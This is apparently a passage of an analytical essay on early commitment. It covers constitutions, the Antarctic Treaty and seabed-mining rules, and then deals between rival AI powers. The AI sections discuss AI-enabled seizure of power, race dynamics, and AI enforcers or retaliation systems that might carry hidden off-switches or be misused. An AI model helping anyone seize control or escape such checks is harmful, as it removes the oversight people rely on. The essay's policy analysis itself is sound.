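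The United States Constitution does not fit the pattern, because it has lasted despite being brief, hard to amend and written by a small elite. Elkins and colleagues compare it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who lived to 122 despite smoking and eating about two pounds of chocolate a week. Its survival is therefore a poor guide to how long other constitutions written in the same way would last.

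If people break constitutions after learning their own positions, the risk of a constitution failing should rise for a while after its founding. In I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), Elkins reports that this risk rises until a constitution is about fifteen years old and then falls. But the founders' retirement could produce the same pattern. Norwegian marriages follow a similar pattern, with divorces peaking after about six years, and a lifted veil of uncertainty seems unlikely to be the cause.

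### Antarctica: claims frozen in 1959

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington in December 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims and recognised none, but both reserved the right to make their own. Article IV left all these positions as they were, so no state gave up a claim or accepted another's by signing. While the treaty is in force, no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a state does in Antarctica can strengthen its case. The treaty also bans military bases and nuclear explosions, and it lets the states that run it inspect one another's stations at any time.

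The signatories of the Antarctic Treaty knew exactly who claimed what, but not what the territory was worth. Nobody had found minerals that could be extracted at a profit, and the treaty does not mention mining. Postponing the dispute over claims was also easier to agree on than settling it, because a freeze required little of them. Britain and Argentina did not have to decide whose claim was better, and the superpowers could build research stations wherever they liked.

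Interest in Antarctic minerals grew after 1973, when oil prices rose and a drilling ship found traces of gas beneath the Ross Sea. In 1977 the states that run the Antarctic Treaty agreed to hold off on mining while they negotiated rules for it. They completed a convention in 1988 that would have allowed some mining under strict conditions, but Australia and France turned against it the following year and it never took effect. In 1991 the treaty states agreed instead on the Madrid Protocol, which bans all mineral activity except scientific research. The 1959 treaty had kept the territorial dispute from blocking a later agreement, though it had not settled who could mine.

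In 2026 the claims are still frozen and the mining ban is still in force. The ban has no expiry date, although people often say it ends in 2048. From that year, any of the states that run the treaty can call a conference to review the protocol. Lifting the ban would require binding rules on mining to replace it, and every state that had a vote in 1991 would have to ratify the change. If a state won approval for a change but ratification stalled, it could eventually withdraw.

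The Antarctic Treaty has survived the Cold War and a war between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands. Its survival is still weak evidence that early agreement binds states that later gain an advantage, because no party has yet turned out to have the better drilling sites. Thick ice and long distances would make most Antarctic mining unprofitable even without a ban. A state that broke the treaty's freeze on territorial claims would also release all the others from it, reviving the disputes and perhaps bringing foreign soldiers to the continent. That danger would make the rule self-enforcing for now, but an observer cannot tell how much of the restraint comes from it and how much from the poor prospects for mining. Russia has already carried out seismic surveys that it calls scientific but critics suspect are prospecting.

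### The deep seabed: rules rewritten in 1994

The seabed beyond national waters holds polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly declared this seabed the common heritage of mankind, by 108 votes to none with 14 abstentions. The United States voted in favour. Few governments could then say when anyone would mine the nodules or how profitable it would be, and the principle did not set each country's share.

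Governments knew much more by 1982, when they completed the mining rules in Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Companies from North America, Western Europe and Japan had spent years developing mining technology, and in 1978 one consortium had lifted hundreds of tonnes of nodules from the Pacific. Countries that mined the same metals on land, such as Zambia and Zaire, could see they would face new competition. Poorer countries without the technology knew they could not mine alone.

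Part XI limited seabed production to protect mines on land. It required mining companies to share technology, on commercial terms, with an international mining company called the Enterprise, which member states would help finance. It also allowed three-quarters of the members to change the mining system for everyone after some years. The United States voted against the convention, Britain and West Germany abstained, and none of the three signed it.

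One of the rules was designed to create uncertainty. A company applying for a site had to survey an area large enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The International Seabed Authority, which administers the rules, then chose which half to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The company did not know which half it would get, so it had a selfish reason to divide the area fairly. Governments kept this rule when they rewrote much of the rest.

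By the early 1990s, metal prices had fallen and mining looked decades away. The convention was about to take effect without most of the rich countries that its supporters expected to pay for the new institutions. In 1994 governments agreed to drop the production limits, the compulsory sharing of technology and the duty to finance the Enterprise. They also let small groups of states with large interests block decisions in the Authority's Council, and they guaranteed a Council seat to whichever state had the largest economy when the convention took effect. Like Vermeule's hypothetical law against thieves who share his name, this clause was worded generally but applied to one known country, the United States. Britain, Germany and Japan then joined. The United States signed the new agreement, but its Senate has never approved it.

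The states that forced the rewriting of Part XI had never accepted the original deal, so it is not a clear case of a commitment problem. They could hold out because their companies had the technology and they could license seabed mining under their own laws. No Antarctic claimant had as good an alternative in 1959. The negotiators also found it easier to agree in 1994 than in 1982, when mining had seemed closer. Positions can become harder to foresee over time, so groups that fail to agree early may get another chance.

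The seabed regime is under much greater strain in 2026 than the Antarctic one. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi 2026) describes how the United States has begun to license commercial mining in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich area between Hawaii and Mexico, under its own law and without the Authority. The Authority has still not adopted rules for commercial mining. Under the 1994 agreement, a state whose company wants to mine can require the Council to finish them within two years. Nauru, a Pacific island state, did this in 2021, and the Council missed the deadline.

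In July 2026, the Council delayed the rules again and extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) confirms that the Authority's annual session ended without agreement. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, while more than 40 governments want a moratorium, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) by the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group. In November, MiningMX's *Deep-sea mining sparks fierce global debate ahead of COP31* (2026) reported that some countries were pushing for a complete ban before that month's climate summit.

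Two companies that hold contracts with the Authority, NORI and TOML, are also testing its power over them in court. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) discusses their case against the Authority, the first contentious case before the Seabed Disputes Chamber. Both companies are subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that applied in 2025 to mine under American law.

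The United States never joined the convention, so it is not breaking a treaty promise. Mathlouthi argues that customary international law still requires it to prevent pollution and to assess environmental harm before mining starts. On this view, those duties are separate from the bargain over who gets the minerals, so a state that rejects the bargain is still bound by them. The duties also matter outside the licensed area, because mining stirs up sediment that drifts across its boundaries.

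No court can compel the United States to accept this argument. Enforcement may still be possible without a world government, and Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, criticise scholars who equate law with a government able to enforce it. Other countries could refuse to buy the metal or to recognise the miners' ownership of it, and banks could refuse to lend. But these countries would face the same difficulty as Weingast's citizens, because a country short of cobalt would gain by buying while the others refused.

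## The argument for agreeing on AI rules before anyone has a decisive lead

Governments that failed to agree on seabed mining in 1982 got a second chance in 1994. Some writers doubt that rivals in AI would get one, because a company or state might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals, and then no longer need anyone's consent. On this view, rivals should agree on how to share power and wealth while each of them could still lose.

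### From company pledges to deals between states

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that AI companies promise in advance to share profits above some enormous threshold. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues developed this idea into the Windfall Clause, a commitment by AI firms to give a significant part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Signing early costs a firm little. If it sees a one in a thousand chance of earning a trillion dollars and pledges half, it gives up an expected $500 million, and it pays nothing unless the windfall arrives. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes O'Keefe and colleagues' main aim as spreading the gains fairly, and examines whether the pledge would also make AI development safer.

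MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, applied the argument to states. They think AI systems may soon take over AI research, causing a very rapid rise in capability called an intelligence explosion. Many of the resulting problems could wait until advanced AI can help solve them, but they list power-sharing among the exceptions. The United States and China could each promise now that, if it won the AI race, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, but once the race was over, the winner would no longer have this reason to share.

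MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same argument about power within one country. Almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no small group should be able to seize the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain that much power from AI, those people will work harder to keep it, and restrictions will come too late.

The domestic argument for agreeing on AI rules early depends less on uncertainty than the international one. Most Americans already know they will never belong to a group that might use AI to seize power, and they will still object to a takeover once they know who the group's members are. Only the few people who find they might succeed have a reason to change their minds. Acting early helps mainly because courts, voters and soldiers can still enforce a restriction against those few.

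### What a guaranteed share is worth

Moorhouse analyzes the international case in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In his example, the United States and China both expect one of them to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both sides agree that the United States wins with probability *p* and China with probability 1 − *p*. Each side's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so each side values going from 10 units to 100 as much as from 1,000 to 10,000.

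The logarithm of 10,000 is 4 and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the expected utility of the United States without a deal is 4*p*. A guaranteed amount is equally good if its logarithm is 4*p*, which makes the American certainty equivalent 10^(4*p*). China's is 10^(4(1 − *p*)). The surplus from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side receives its certainty equivalent:

Surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*))

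| Chance that the United States wins | Least the United States would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | 8,990 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

At even odds, each side would gain from any deal that guaranteed it more than 100 units, and an equal split would give each 5,000. Some deal remains possible at any odds short of certainty, but the terms become very unequal as one side becomes more likely to win. If the United States had a 99% chance of winning, it would demand more than 91% of everything.

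The surplus falls slowly at first as the favourite's chance of winning rises. When that chance is 75%, about nine-tenths of the total is still left to bargain over, and both sides would accept an equal split until it reached about 92.5%. On these figures, the two powers can still make a good deal when everyone knows who is ahead, as long as the leader could lose.

Forethought also argues that outsiders have reason to welcome such a deal, because it would preserve more than one political system, and people could compare the systems and perhaps move between them. It is doubtful, though, that the deal would fit Moorhouse's description of voluntary deals as improving the prospects of everyone who makes them while hurting nobody else. If the 10,000 units are all the world's future resources, an agreement between the US and China to divide them leaves nothing for India or Brazil. The two powers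 would be uncertain only about their own positions, like the ten people who agreed on a rule at an eleventh person's expense.

### Why news reduces the surplus

Moorhouse argues that both sides should expect the surplus to shrink as they learn more. If they use all the information they have, today's estimate of *p* already includes any trend they can foresee, so tomorrow's estimate may be higher or lower but on average will equal today's.

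Suppose each side has an even chance of winning, and a test of new AI systems is about to show which is ahead. After the test, the United States will have either a 90% or a 10% chance of winning. The surplus falls from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever side does better.

News also lowers the expected surplus when one side already leads. Suppose the United States has a 90% chance of winning, and news will move this to either 81% or 99% with equal probability. The surplus is now 6,016, and it will become 8,256 at 81% or 879 at 99%. The average of the two is about 4,568. It is lower than the present surplus, even though the race is as likely as not to become closer, because the lead growing to 99% reduces the surplus by more than the lead shrinking to 81% raises it.

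The leader may still want to wait. If the two sides always divided the surplus equally, the United States would get 6,989 units by signing before the news and either 5,866 or 9,560 by waiting, a gamble it values at about 7,488. China would get 3,011 units by signing early, but it values waiting at only about 1,349. China can therefore offer the United States better terms for signing early. If the United States gets 8,000 units and China gets 2,000, both do better than by waiting. Moorhouse concludes that the two sides should always be able to find an early deal that both prefer to a later one.

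The underlying idea comes from the economics of insurance. Suppose a thousand families each own a house, and lightning will destroy one of the houses next year. The families can all pay into a fund to rebuild it. But if someone first publishes a perfect forecast of which house it will be, 999 families no longer need insurance, and nobody will insure the family that does. The damage is the same, but one family now bears all of it. Economists credit Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) with showing that public information can do this kind of harm. Denderski and Stoltenberg (2017) describe an international version, in which better forecasts of each country's income make it harder for countries to insure one another.

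More information can also help risk sharing, however. Denderski and Stoltenberg (2015), in *On Positive Value of Information in Risk Sharing*, studied countries that have private information about their future incomes and whose agreements are hard to enforce. Countries that privately expect a bad year are the most eager to share risks, which makes the others wary of joining them. Better public information reduces this problem, though it also leaves less risk to share.

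Rivals in AI also have private knowledge about their own systems. If China proposed an equal split, American officials might infer that Chinese research was going badly, and refuse. Reliable public evidence about both countries' systems could remove that suspicion, though it would also show who was ahead. Moorhouse avoids the problem by assuming that both sides agree on the odds.

Information can also help the losing side. *The Two Faces of Information* points out that public information weakens insurance markets but lets people protect themselves better against shocks. A state that learns early that it is falling behind can look for allies or strengthen its defences without an agreement with the leader.

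### Caution and overconfidence

The surplus depends heavily on how much the two sides dislike risk. If utility is linear, so that every extra unit is worth the same, each side values an even chance of 10,000 units or 1 unit at 5,000.5 units. The two sides' valuations then add up to everything there is to divide, so there is no surplus.

Economists use an index of relative risk aversion on which linear utility scores 0, square-root utility 0.5 and logarithmic utility 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that US federal guidelines for weighing costs and benefits assume a score of 1.4, so logarithmic utility is not an extreme assumption about how individuals treat their own money. The table applies each score to Moorhouse's example. The last column gives the highest chance of winning that both sides can assign themselves while a split that satisfies both still exists.

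| Index of risk aversion | Surplus at even odds | Surplus at 90% | Highest confidence compatible with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 (square root) | 4,900 | 1,763 | 70% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 9,800 | 6,016 | 92.5% |
| 1.4 | 9,989 | 9,809 | 99% |

A household's second million buys less important things than its first, but a government might not value the world's resources this way. A leader who wants to spread an ideology across as many planets as possible may value the last unit as much as the first, and Forethought acknowledges that some moral goals scale like this. But one cautious side is enough for a deal, because the other side can in effect sell it insurance. If the United States has linear utility and China, the cautious side, has logarithmic utility, then at even odds the United States will demand about 5,000 units and China only 100, which leaves a surplus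 of 4,900.

Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. If both sides have logarithmic utility and each thinks its chance of winning is 95%, each will demand about 6,310 of the 10,000 units, and no split can satisfy both. Like the overconfident parties choosing an electoral rule, they cannot both be right. They can still make a deal if each puts its chance at 92%, so the margin for error is large. With square-root utility, which makes them more tolerant of risk, they cannot make a deal even if each puts its chance at 75%. Moderate overconfidence therefore prevents a deal only when the two sides are fairly tolerant of risk.

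### Rank, and leads that are not decisive

Some leaders may care more about outranking their rival than about how much they control. If each side wants only to finish first, one side's gain is the other's loss, and they have nothing to gain by sharing. If they also value resources for their own sake, their concern for rank may rule out an equal split but still allow an unequal one. Suppose each side values being ahead as much as a tenfold increase in its resources, and values a tie half as much. If the United States has a 90% chance of winning, it will refuse an equal split that it would have accepted if it cared only about resources. But it will accept 6,000 units to China's 4,000, because that guarantees it first place. China will accept too, since without a deal it would probably end up with 1 unit.

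In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to estimate how much competition for first place makes AI companies hurry. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies cross this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months, and the probability falls to about 4%. Each company hurries partly because it wants the commercial prize and partly because it bears only some of the danger it creates. Removing the competition for the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap between the two probabilities. Competition accounts for less of the gap if the other cause is removed first, and its average share over the two orders is 65%.

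Because Gan set the strength of the competition to make the laboratories choose the speed he had assumed, these figures do not measure how much real companies care about winning. His results show how strong the desire for first place would need to be to explain such a race, and suggest that sharing the prize could slow it. They also suggest that one laboratory would achieve much less by slowing down alone than all three would under a common rule.

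A lead may also turn out not to be decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate what a country would gain by racing, and that racing makes its opponents more likely to race too. Suppose the loser in Moorhouse's example kept 1,000 units, perhaps because it had nuclear weapons, and the winner got 9,000. At even odds, each side would demand the square root of 9,000 × 1,000, or 3,000 units, and the surplus would be 4,000. If the winner got 6,000 and the loser 4,000, the surplus would be only about 200. The two sides would gain less from an early deal and have less need to hurry, because the loser would still have something to bargain with afterwards.

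Some gains from agreement do not depend on uncertainty about the winner. Suppose both sides have linear utility and are racing for a prize of 10,000 units, but racing brings a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. At even odds, racing is worth about 4,500 units to each side, so an agreement that removed the danger would produce a surplus of 1,000. If one side instead has a 99% chance of winning when no disaster occurs, racing is worth about 8,910 to it and 90 to its rival, and the surplus is still 1,000. Rivals could therefore agree on safety rules after the leader was known, so long as the leader believed that racing endangered it too.

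### What rivals know about one another

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found a different reason to prefer a race in which nobody knows who is ahead. Each team in their model has an ability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its ability minus its safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.7 runs a 30% risk of disaster if it wins.

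In one example, two teams have abilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and each thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own ability or its rival's, both choose full safety, because cutting safety slightly would raise a team's chance of winning, but the extra danger would at least cancel out that gain. The overall risk of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own ability, and 42% if both abilities are public.

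Public information is dangerous when it shows that the race is close. Suppose one team is ahead by 0.3. If it chose full safety, its rival could win by cutting its own safety to just below 0.7. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.3 and accept a 70% chance of disaster. If it led by 1 or more, it could choose full safety and still win, so public information that shows a large lead is reassuring.

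The risk-free case also requires that teams not know their own ability, which is hard to imagine for companies that constantly test their systems. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper, narrows the result further. It finds that public knowledge of abilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead makes victory much more likely. In less decisive races, the danger falls more when rivals learn they are far apart than it rises when they learn they are close.

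Bova and colleagues added a Windfall Clause to Armstrong's model, under which firms pledge part of the prize to good causes. Sharing the prize narrows the gap between winning and losing, so firms take fewer risks to win. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.25, and each firm thinks a rival's victory would be half as bad as a disaster. Without a clause, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If firms value a dollar given to good causes at 60 cents, a pledge of 62.5% of the prize makes full safety the leader's best choice and raises its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.75 of the full prize.

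They found that firms would often be more willing to join a late clause like this one than an early one. Firms that know how close the race is can pledge just enough to make it safe, whereas firms that don't yet know must pledge the whole prize to guarantee safety in every case. This is the reverse of Moorhouse's conclusion, because the gain here comes from avoiding a disaster rather than from insuring against defeat.

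Bova and colleagues also concluded that firms would rarely want to leave an early clause after learning who was ahead. Their formulas support this only when the lead is small, because a leader far enough ahead can win safely without the clause. In their standard example, a leader who had pledged the whole prize on the same terms would receive 0.6. It would do better without the clause whenever its lead exceeded 0.3, which happens in about 72% of races. Even if firms valued donated money at 90 cents on the dollar, the leader would prefer to withdraw in about 60% of races.

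*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, self-interested firms will not keep racing and can slow down without a regulator. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or slowing down can persist. Slowing down is harder to sustain when firms can hide new systems until they release them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

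In the other model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops developing AI cannot start again. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop before the danger passes a certain point. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes. But finding out faster can also do harm when the firms only partly trust each other, because each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

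Armstrong and colleagues wrote about knowing who is ahead, while Fudenberg and Koh wrote about knowing whether a rival has slowed down. An ideal inspection would reveal only whether a rival has slowed down. In practice, an inspector who counts a company's chips or tests its models will also learn something about who is ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI negotiators could study each side's secrets, report only the agreed terms and forget everything else.

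### Making the winner keep its promise

In Moorhouse's example, the winner would give up about 5,000 units under an equal split, so the deal has the same commitment problem as the treaty over the gas field. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said he would prefer a slower race if competitors slowed down too. He added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement", according to Fudenberg and Koh.

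A deal can be worth accepting even if it might not hold. Suppose a government expects its chance of winning to fall from 50% to 30% if its rival cheats, because it will have trusted the deal and slowed down. With logarithmic utility, it should still accept an equal split unless it thinks the chance of cheating is above 68%. With square-root utility, the limit is about 50%. These limits allow for considerable distrust, but a government that expects any rival with a decisive advantage to cheat will still refuse.

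One of Forethought's proposals is balanced growth, in which the two powers would expand in proportion, watch each other closely and retaliate against small violations before they became large. The Soviet Union and the United States used satellites and inspections to verify their limits on nuclear weapons, and limited missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. Rivals in AI might similarly keep the ability to disable each other's systems.

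As with the gas field, retaliation deters only while it can still do damage, so balanced growth fails if one hidden step can be decisive. Moorhouse worries that a state could build the necessary technology in secret. In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) proposes audits that catch 80% of violations and penalties within 72 hours. If the audits are independent, a violator who must evade three has less than a 1% chance of succeeding, but one who must evade only one has a 20% chance. Young's proof that cooperation can last relies on a theorem for games in which everyone sees every violation, although his model allows audits to miss some. His main penalty is exclusion from a shared pool of AI models, which would matter little to a developer well ahead of the pool.

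The powers could also make shorter agreements and renegotiate them, for example every 20 years. But whoever was stronger at the end of each period could demand better terms, and both would have a reason to race as the date approached.

A government could also take the more unusual step of binding itself with an AI system that would automatically retaliate against a rival's violations, or damage the country's own assets if the government broke the deal. A president who wanted to break the agreement would then have to overcome a system that an earlier president had installed. It would be hard to prove to the rival that the system works as described, because an inspection could miss a hidden instruction that would switch it off. The system could also punish a violation that never happened, and the more reliably it binds the government, the harder such a mistake would be to stop.

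Moorhouse's third main proposal is a joint enforcer, an impartial military force that the two powers would build and place under AI systems both had helped design. He recognises the traditional objection that an enforcer strong enough to restrain great powers is also the most valuable thing in the world to capture. He thinks AI might weaken this objection, because the designers could in principle make the system's motives easy to check and hard to alter. The two powers would still have to create a decisive strategic advantage and trust that nobody, including the enforcer, would misuse it.

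The powers could instead merge gradually by jointly running some functions, as European states did with trade and later currency. They would then depend on each other too much to separate easily. But this integration took Europe decades, and an intelligence explosion might last only a few years.

Moorhouse is unsure whether any of these methods would work but is more hopeful than not, and he suggests combining several. Many of the strongest methods need AI systems capable enough to monitor a superpower and reliable enough for its rival to trust. If such systems arrive only during the intelligence explosion, the two sides will have little time to test them before one side is nearly certain to win.

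## Who still does not know where they will stand in AI

Whether there is still time to agree on rules for AI depends on who has to agree. The head of a leading AI company may not be able to guess which company will have the best model in a year, but the government of Portugal can be fairly sure that no Portuguese company will. Buchanan and Tullock's equality condition allows large differences in wealth and power, as long as nobody can use them to predict who will keep winning. In late 2026, some of the parties to a possible agreement on AI come close to meeting that condition, and others are far from it.

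### The leading developers

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the contest for the strongest model as largely between three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. First place in the rankings of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, passed from Google to Anthropic within weeks in October and November 2026, with OpenAI second.

Such changes show that the race is close, but they can make it look less predictable than it is. Suppose three equally good companies each release a model every three months, one month apart, and each new model is slightly better than the one released the month before. First place will change every month, although no company is gaining on the others. A company with a real lead could also spend a few weeks in second place before releasing its best work. Peter Wildeford, a commentator quoted in *AI R&D Is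 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), points out that AI companies have internal models more powerful than the ones they sell.

Each company therefore knows more about its own prospects than the public does, but it has to guess about its rivals. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki wanted developers to use the measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. He acknowledged that publishing the record would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for standards was more urgent. Anthropic's chief science officer responded in December with his own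 company's curve (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

The two curves do not show who is ahead. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI also measured its loss on its own code, so the result would not be comparable with a rival's loss on different text.

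Revenue may be a better guide to the future. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that in early 2026 Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. At those rates, the faster-growing company could start with half its rival's revenue and overtake it in about eight months. It could then spend the extra revenue on computing power. Todd did not assume that Anthropic could keep this up, and few companies of any size have grown so fast for long.

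These three companies come closest to meeting Buchanan and Tullock's condition. Each has recently led or come close, and each can expect to be behind at some point in the next year. Smaller developers have much less reason to expect to lead, so a rule that suits the three companies might not suit them.

### The United States and China

American models have been ahead of Chinese ones for years, but observers disagree about how far. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of capability. By that index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

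By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the performance gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed" and reported that the lead had changed hands several times since early 2025, according to Business Today (2026). The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026, compared with a gap of between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023.

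Later estimates disagree too. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. But CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V4 model was only about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. CAISI also thought the gap was widening, The Decoder reports. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers.

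Some of this disagreement is about which units to use for the gap between models. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145. That gap can be described as 6% or as seven months, because an OpenAI model released in April had already passed 145. The percentage means little, since the index has no natural zero. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the same gap would be 16%.

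Estimates of the gap between the US and China may also depend on who makes them. US government testers found China falling further behind, while a Chinese state newspaper reported near parity. Both may be reporting honestly, but officials in Washington and Beijing who read only their own side's figures would disagree about who is likely to win.

The current gap between the United States and China in AI is only one guide to the future gap. Stanford puts private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, excluding Chinese state spending. Leicht points out in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the United States also controls a major part of the supply of AI chips. Both facts make a continued American lead more likely.

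Gul, by contrast, describes a Chinese industry with dozens of capable developers that keep surprising even specialists. In June 2026, the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month, it was among the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Popularity there depends on price as well as quality, so the ranking doesn't show that Meituan is at the frontier, but the model's success suggests that export controls are a less reliable barrier than an American planner might hope.

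The equality condition holds only weakly between the two countries. Both can predict that the United States will probably still be ahead in a year, but not whether a lead of several months will be decisive or will last until it matters. As Moorhouse's example showed, a favourite that could still lose gains from insuring itself, so the remaining uncertainty may be enough for a deal, though probably not on equal terms.

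### Developers and governments

Companies and governments do not exchange roles, so a developer considering a rule about inspections knows it will be inspected, and a government knows it will do the inspecting. Similarly, a ban on burning brush was a different kind of choice for Brennan and Buchanan's landowners than for the legislators.

Companies and governments may be unsure which of them will be stronger. A government can currently fine a company, seize its computers or arrest its directors. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people seeking power could use AI of intermediate ability to take lasting control of a country or an AI company. If they succeeded, better AI developed later could not undo their takeover, because they would control that AI too.

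Developers also know much more than governments about how soon this could happen. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of its report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read both versions and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

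METR published a longer study of Anthropic alongside that review, but the company removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that the details could speed up other developers. That is a sensible precaution, but it leaves legislators almost as ignorant as Anthropic's rivals. Mowshowitz backed a proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

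Developers and governments each know which side of a rule they will be on, so Buchanan and Tullock's condition fails between them. It may hold better among politicians. A party that could be in opposition after the next election has a selfish reason to limit what any government may do with AI, including its own.

### Everyone else

Most countries can predict their position well, because they have almost no chance of controlling the leading systems. Leicht argues that the governments of middle powers have no leverage over the United States and China and know less about AI than either. They also fear losing access to American chips and models. His example is an American plan to sort countries into three tiers for buying advanced chips. It put India in the second tier and split the European Union across tiers, yet neither fought hard to change it. Leicht takes this as evidence that their diplomats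 didn't understand what was at stake, but they may have understood and concluded that protest was useless.

These countries can still use good AI. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. But a country that relies on open-weight models needs a foreign company to keep giving them away, and it still needs chips to run them.

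Under the argument from uncertainty, the leaders have no selfish reason to include countries that cannot win. Those countries might still benefit indirectly. If the United States and China each fear losing, both will want protection for the loser, and a rule that protected "any state without a leading system" would also cover Brazil. But the two powers could just as easily write a rule that protected only each other. Even a clause written in general terms can apply to a single known country, as one did in the 1994 seabed agreement.

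Outsiders need something to bargain with more than they need uncertainty. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries. They also note that AI researchers can influence companies now by choosing where to work, and will lose most of that influence once AI does their jobs. Researchers therefore have their own deadline for using it, which does not depend on whether people know which company will win.

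### What acceleration does to a lead

METR estimated that Anthropic has been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The evaluators also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

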